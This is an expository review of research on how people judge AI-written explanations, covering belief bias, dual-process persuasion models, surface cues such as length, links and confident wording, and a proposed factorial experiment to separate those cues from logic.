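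The 604 participants agreed with 85.2% of the answers with consistent explanations and 62.3% of those with contradictory ones. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on agreement. This is good evidence that contradictions make explanations less convincing, but it doesn't establish that people were checking the logic. A statement that tourists dive at the site all year is a reason to think that diving is possible, so someone who only weighed the facts for and against Theta's answer would have been less likely to agree with it, even without noticing the contradiction.

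Noticing contradictions helps people only if explanations of wrong answers contain more of them than explanations of right answers. In this experiment they didn't, so people who rejected contradictory explanations also rejected many right answers. Kim and colleagues found three contradictions in twelve explanations of wrong answers and none in twelve explanations of right ones, which suggests contradictions are a useful warning in practice, but the sample is tiny.

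Some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines before they saw the questions. They agreed with only 57.1% of answers with contradictory explanations, but still agreed with 87.3% of answers with consistent explanations. The video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions without making them more suspicious in general. Videos that presented the models as tools or companions did not have this effect.

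### Conclusions that people already believe

Much of the psychological research on how well people judge logic concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the standard experiments, which used syllogisms, or arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

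One of their arguments is roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, although few people believe its conclusion. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is believable, but it doesn't follow from the same premises, because they allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

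The researchers told students to assume the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often the students said yes.

| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

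Both logic and belief affected which conclusions students accepted. In every experiment, validity increased acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the second, it raised acceptance by 49 points for unbelievable conclusions and 20 points for believable ones. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance in the third experiment, which put more stress on accepting only conclusions that had to follow.

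Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for this pattern in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. In the "selective scrutiny" account, people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. In the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, so they may accept a believable conclusion that the premises allow but don't prove.

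Evans and colleagues had some students think aloud, and the recordings give little support to selective scrutiny, the idea that people check an argument's logic mainly when they disbelieve its conclusion. If that were true, the students should have mentioned the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. But the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell only slightly, from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, a later study of how long people looked at each part of an argument, also favours a different account, in which people process belief and logic in parallel and need extra time when the two conflict.

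### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

Both explanations assume that people reason less well about believable conclusions. Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this in 2010, arguing that believability makes people more willing to call an argument valid but doesn't affect how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

The percentages in the table aren't enough to tell whether believability changes people's sensitivity to validity or only their threshold for accepting an argument. The usual formula for sensitivity, d', assumes that valid arguments vary as much as invalid ones in how convincing they seem. Under that assumption, d' in the second experiment is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, a large difference. But if valid arguments vary twice as much, a single level of sensitivity and a lower threshold for believable conclusions would produce all four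 percentages almost exactly. Researchers therefore began asking people how sure they were of each judgement, which shows how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments changes together as the threshold moves.

Later results mostly support the view that believability affects how readily people accept a conclusion. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms, though not for simple ones. According to a summary in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, believability in that work consistently changed people's threshold for accepting a conclusion, but affected accuracy only under certain conditions, such as when people had greater cognitive ability or unlimited time.

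*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* asked people which of two syllogisms was valid, so that a general readiness to accept arguments would not help them choose. The experiments found no evidence of belief bias when both syllogisms were in view, but when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Someone reading an AI explanation is usually in a similar position, with one argument and nothing to compare it with.

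Results for everyday arguments differ in some ways from those for syllogisms. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful replication of the finding that people prefer arguments that match their beliefs. Participants also rated inconsistent arguments below good ones but above appeals to authority, so a contradiction doesn't always make an argument seem worse than other bad arguments. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) found that people were better at telling good political arguments from bad ones when they believed the claims more strongly. This is the opposite of the usual pattern for syllogisms, and it appeared only in the signal-detection analysis.

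### Belief and errors in AI reasoning

Park and colleagues' results are a rough test of these ideas on AI explanations, because half of the verdicts went against the majority view. When the reasoning had no errors, average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 with correct verdicts and 2.54 with incorrect ones.

| | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict | d', correct verdict | d', incorrect verdict |
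|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.78 | 1.39 |

When the verdict was incorrect, people were mainly more willing to object, as Dube, Rotello and Heit argued for syllogisms. They reported more errors of every kind, but they also reported far more in reasoning that had none, and d' was no higher for any kind of error. This doesn't suggest that they examined conclusions they disliked more closely. The lower d' values for incorrect verdicts are less certain, because each percentage comes from about 100 people and even the largest drop, for missing steps, is only about twice its standard error.

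Misinterpreted necessity, in which people ask only whether a conclusion could be true, would help explain why they notice contradictions more than missing steps. A conclusion could still be true if a step is missing, but an explanation that contradicts itself can't all be true. But missing steps are also harder to see, which would produce the same result, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

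Belief bias could also partly explain the results of the headline experiment. Validity seemed to matter only when the AI defended false headlines, which people initially found implausible. This fits the finding that logic matters more when people disbelieve the conclusion, although the evidence that validity mattered more for false headlines than for true ones was weak.

### Valid arguments from false premises

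The hardest errors to catch are false premises in valid arguments, such as the claim about matte black paint on flight recorders, because checking the logic reveals nothing wrong.

Evans and colleagues point out that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise or premises that can't all be true together. A reader who knows that flight recorders are orange can therefore work backwards and infer that something is wrong with the claim about the paint, but a reader who doesn't know the colour can't do this.

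Park and colleagues came close to testing this case when they gave readers reasoning that had no planted errors but led to an incorrect verdict. If the verdicts were wrong and the reasoning was valid, some premise must have been false. The 27% of readers who reported an error may then have been right, although the researchers counted their reports as false alarms. Most readers didn't report an error, but average agreement with the verdict was still low because people could rely on their own moral views.

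Readers are more easily misled on factual questions they can't answer themselves. When the explanations were consistent, they agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83.3% of the time. Even a valid argument gives readers reason to trust its conclusion only if they have reason to trust its premises. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. If each premise has a 10% chance of being false, that limit is 20% for two premises and 100% for ten, so validity alone doesn't make the conclusion likely to be true.

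Checking the steps of an explanation can fail to expose an error, as in the question about grains of rice on a Go board. If the number of grains doubles on each of *n* squares, the last square holds 2^(*n* − 1) grains. That formula is correct for any number of squares, so checking it can't reveal that ChatGPT started with the wrong board size.

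## How surface cues and logic combine in a reader's judgement

A reader takes in an explanation's argument, length, tone and citations together, so the effect of one may depend on the others. For example, a missing step in the argument might reduce a reader's trust less if the text is full of technical terms or the reader doesn't care about the answer.

### Two ways to form an opinion

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if they find them good. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simpler cue, such as the speaker's expertise, and may hardly think about the arguments. Thinking about the content of a message is called "elaboration", and people do more of it when they have a reason to, such as a personal stake in the outcome, and when they have the knowledge and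 time.

At about the same time, Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model, which makes a similar distinction. Systematic readers examine the content, while heuristic readers apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken put more stress on people doing both at once. For example, a reader may check an argument and still give weight to the writer's credentials.

Both models predict that the quality of an argument matters more to people who are willing and able to check it, and that surface cues matter more to everyone else. In an early test, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. People with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the speaker's likability. Of the two factors, only likability affected people without a stake.

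Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that this result is ambiguous. A listener can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about them, so people with a stake may also have been following a cue. Their own experiment kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality.

### Argument quality against expertise

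Petty and colleagues played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that recommended a compulsory exam for final-year students. Half the students expected changes the following year and half in ten years, as in Petty and Cacioppo's later experiment on the number of arguments. The researchers attributed the recommendation either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The strong arguments used statistics and other data, such as a claim that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

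The researchers assigned all three features at random, with about 18 students in each of the eight combinations. The table shows students' average attitude to the exam in standard deviations, where higher means more favourable. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Next year, expert source | Next year, school class | In ten years, expert source | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
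| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect the students, strong arguments raised their attitudes by an average of 1.1 standard deviations and an expert source raised them by 0.1. When it wouldn't affect them, strong arguments raised their attitudes by 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. The drop in the effect of argument quality is about 2.5 times its standard error, and the rise in the effect of expertise is about twice its standard error, so the predicted rise has weaker support than the predicted drop.

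Students with a stake in the exam didn't remember more of the arguments than other students, and those who remembered more didn't agree more. Agreement seems to have depended more on what students thought of the arguments than on how many they remembered.

The experiment also shows that cues and arguments are hard to separate. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger difference than between the national commission and the school class (6.8 against 5.7). An AI explanation comes with no credentials, so readers may judge the writer's expertise largely from the argument itself.

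### Criticisms of the two-route models

This experiment classed arguments as strong if other students had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts, regardless of whether the conclusions followed or the statistics were true. The main prediction is therefore partly circular, since people who think more about such arguments will naturally have more favourable thoughts. The result also has limited bearing on AI explanations, because an invented statistic could have counted as a strong argument, and the students with the most at stake would then have been the most persuaded by it. The experiment is good evidence that people with a stake pay more attention to content, but not that they notice when it is false or illogical.

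Kruglanski and Thompson proposed in 1999 that persuasion has only one route. Participants in the Missouri experiment needed only a sentence to take in the expertise cue but a whole recording to take in the arguments, so the results may reflect how much effort each kind of information required. If so, a simple argument should also sway uninvolved people, and complicated credentials should not.

The elaboration likelihood model is hard to refute because the same feature can affect readers in different ways. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when they had little at stake but disrupted their thinking when they had a lot at stake. A long explanation could similarly persuade because its length acts as a cue, because it contains more reasons, or because it discourages the reader from checking. Unless researchers say in advance which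 effect they expect, the model can fit almost any result.

"Involvement", the psychologists' term for having a stake in an issue, also covers several different things. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that the effect of involvement depended on the kind of stake:

| What the issue affects | Effect of greater involvement |
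|---|---|
| A goal the person hopes to reach soon, such as graduating | Strong arguments persuade more, and weak ones less, though the second effect is inconsistent |
| The person's enduring values | Arguments persuade less |
| The impression the person makes on others | Arguments persuade slightly less |

Only the first row fits the prediction that people who care more respond more to argument quality. Someone asking a chatbot about their own medicine probably belongs in that row. Someone asking about abortion may care just as much but be harder to persuade with any argument. A dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes even the results for personal goals as somewhat unstable and suggests that involvement leads to unbiased thinking only when people have few existing ideas about the topic.

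### What quiz players looked for in explanations

Students could judge for themselves whether an anecdote about a friend was a good reason for an exam, but AI explanations often concern things the reader doesn't know. Several studies from 2026 examine which features of these explanations people respond to. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. In one part of the game, players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

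In another part of the game, players also decided whether to delegate to an AI teammate, which they could mute to stop it answering for the team. They chose before seeing the AI's output for the next question, so the study's analysis of explanations covers only which answers players adopted.

The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was correct and which of two explanations players chose. The best predictor of correctness was how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, with 76% accuracy. Citing specific clues as evidence reached 74% and coherent reasoning 72%. Other features predicted the players' choices better. The presence of quotation marks predicted 70% of choices, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and words shared with the question 63%. Citing clues was the only feature among the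 best predictors of both.

Gor and colleagues conclude that people trust surface signals instead of signs of good reasoning. Their data only partly support this, because they observed the features rather than assigning them. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence. If it could answer a question correctly, it may have given higher ratings to explanations that reached that answer. Players who didn't know the answer couldn't have done this. The percentages also have different baselines. Always predicting "correct" would be right for 59.4% of AI answers, while guessing which of two explanations a team chose would be right 50% of the time.

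Quotation marks may also be more than a surface cue here. Players had heard the question, and the quotation marks showed them which words to compare with it. One team switched to an answer with a lower confidence score because the explanation for it cited the question's text, and the answer was right.

A researcher who watched recordings of the games also judged that players who revised their answers seldom did so because of an explanation (4.4% of decisions). They mostly followed agreement between the two AIs (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%). Their accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AI answers to 81.7% afterwards, so whatever cues they used did little harm overall.

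### Links and confident wording outside the laboratory

Larger datasets show how features correlate with persuasion in ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They also asked eight language models, including GPT-5.5, to play the original poster and decide whether each reply would change their mind. People wrote all the replies, so the study concerns human text. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of success, controlling for the other features.

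| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists or similar formatting | 1.06 (not quite significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The models were poor substitutes for human readers. Their agreement with the posters' own verdicts ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reason for caution about studies that use AI judges to measure how persuasive a text is.

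Replies to a posted opinion were more successful with people when they used new words, whereas the quiz players preferred explanations that shared words with the question. The two tasks differ enough to explain this, because someone who posts an opinion has already considered their own reasons and needs new ones, while a quiz player wants an answer that fits the clues.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these, the user responded to a recommendation or to a claim that could be true or false. An AI classifier labelled each of those messages as accepting, checking (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging the reply. Users checked or challenged the reply 28.7% of the time.

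When a chatbot's reply contained a web address, checking was 1.73 times as likely relative to accepting, and challenging was 1.86 times as likely. Links were therefore associated with more persuasion on Reddit and more questioning of chatbots, but they may not have caused either. A Reddit user who adds a link may also have put more work into the argument, and a chatbot may give links mostly when the user has already asked for sources or the topic is contested.

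Confident wording is similarly hard to interpret. It was associated with slightly more success on Reddit, but chatbot users were slightly more likely to challenge a confident reply (1.08 times as likely, relative to accepting it). In the experiment on moral judgements, however, people reported fewer errors when the tone was confident. Chatbots may sound confident more often in conversations where they make mistakes, which could explain the extra challenges. Biswas and Lin couldn't test this because their data don't show which replies were correct. The data also leave out anyone who checked a reply elsewhere and didn't mention it.

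Features of the reply predicted the user's reaction poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.55, while the topic, the purpose of the first request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59. Users who questioned most replies were much more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help than in those about writing. That fits the dual-process models, since someone who runs faulty code has a reason to question it and a way to discover the fault. But people who ask about code may also differ from those who ask about writing.

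### More reliance without better decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment that varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were. Researchers showed 320 people facts about real students or workers, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a class or the worker earned more than a certain amount. Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or "propaganda and logical fallacies".

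Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with showing its prediction alone. The persuasive style came close to significance, and the propaganda style did not. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have helped a little. If people followed 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, a difference that could easily go undetected with 80 people per group. In a further analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would have cancelled this small benefit.

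The researchers assigned the style of each text, but each style combined several features. The propaganda prompt asked for bad arguments and also produced grand language. One such text described a worker "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". If people discounted these texts, they may have disliked the tone, noticed the poor reasoning or both. Participants could see the facts behind each prediction and learned after each judgement whether they had been right, so they were better placed to resist false explanations than most chatbot users.

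### Why the effects can't be ranked

Comparing results from separate experiments can't show whether length matters more than citations. One citation raised trust by 0.37 points on a ten-point scale, and added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Dividing each figure by its standard deviation would put them in the same units, but trust in an answer and satisfaction with an explanation are different things.

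The size of an effect also depends on how much the researchers changed the feature. Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations of about 115 words with ones of about 34, and comparing 60 words with 34 would probably have shown a smaller difference. Length and citations also have no common unit of measurement. Effects vary with the reader too. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed people without a degree much more than it impressed researchers.

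Observational studies of several features avoid some of these problems because every feature has the same readers and the same outcome. But the features come in bundles. Long texts usually contain more claims and more technical terms than short ones, so a comparison of long and short texts measures several effects at once. If claims are the only thing that comes with the extra words, then

apparent effect of a word = effect of the word itself + (effect of a claim × extra claims per word)

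Suppose 100 extra words usually bring three extra claims, each claim raises belief by 0.3 points, and length itself has no effect. An extra 100 words will still seem to raise belief by 0.9 points.

Researchers can count the claims and control for their number statistically, but this works well only if length and the number of claims vary separately. If two features have a correlation of r, estimating their separate effects as precisely as if they were unrelated takes 1 / (1 − r²) times as much data, or about five times as much when r is 0.9. In the chatbot conversations, web addresses had a correlation of 0.957 with a broader measure of inspectable evidence, so separating their effects would take about twelve times as much data. Biswas and Lin therefore analysed one feature at a time, and each of their estimates includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany that feature.

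Someone studying how readers react to the long replies that chatbots actually write can measure the combined effect of the words and the claims, but a developer deciding whether to shorten those replies without removing any claims needs to separate the two effects.

### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment can separate features that usually occur together by showing readers every combination of them. Steyvers and colleagues did this for length and certainty but didn't vary the logic. Cruz and Lombrozo varied the quality of the explanations and found that adding jargon roughly halved the gap in satisfaction between complete and circular ones. One would expect this result if a cue displaces logic, but it covers only one cue and how satisfying people found the text, not whether they accepted an answer.

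A fuller experiment could use puzzles about an imaginary museum, so that nobody knows the answers beforehand:

| Argument | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Valid | Every bronze object is in Room 4. The helmet is bronze. So the helmet is in Room 4. |
| Flawed | Every bronze object is in Room 4. The helmet is metal. So the helmet is in Room 4. |

All the reasons are true, but in the flawed version the helmet is iron and stands in Room 2. Only one word differs, so the two versions match in length and tone. The researchers would add or leave out each of four cues: extra text that only repeats the reasons, confident wording, technical terms that replace plain ones, and a reference to the museum's catalogue. They would pay half the readers for each correct judgement and the other half a fixed amount.

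Six features with two versions each make 2⁶, or 64, cells. If 280 people judged 16 explanations each, every cell would receive 70 judgements. That is few for a single cell, but each comparison uses all the data. To study confident wording, the researchers would average over the other cues and over payment, which leaves four groups of 1,120 judgements. Here are two results they might find, with invented figures for how often readers accept the answer:

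| | Without the cue | With the cue, if it only makes readers readier to accept | With the cue, if it displaces logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Flawed argument | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| d' | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

In both cases, the cue makes flawed arguments more acceptable. Only in the last column does it make readers worse at telling valid arguments from flawed ones. An equation for acceptance captures the difference:

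z(acceptance) = a + bV + cS + dVS

V is 1 for a valid argument and 0 for a flawed one, and S is 1 when the cue is present. The coefficient b is the weight readers give to logic without the cue, and c is how much the cue helps a flawed argument. The interaction, d, is how much the cue changes the weight of logic, so a clearly negative d would show that the cue displaces logic. It is about 0 in the middle column and −0.46 in the last one. The percentages are less reliable because the gap between valid and flawed arguments falls from 30 to 26 points in the middle column, even though readers distinguish them equally well with and without the cue.

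The standard error of d would be about 0.08 if the 1,120 judgements in each group were independent, so the experiment could probably detect a displacement half as large as the one in the table. The dual-process models predict that d will be closer to zero among readers whose pay depends on being right. Testing this requires comparing two values of d, each from half the readers, which doubles the standard error to about 0.16.

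The same data would show whether the effects of cues add together. If confident wording and a catalogue reference each raise z by 0.3 alone but by only 0.4 together, readers are treating them partly as the same evidence.

The puzzles contain no false premises, but the researchers could add some by calling an iron helmet bronze in some explanations and letting half the readers check the catalogue. They could then see whether confident wording or a reference makes readers less likely to check.
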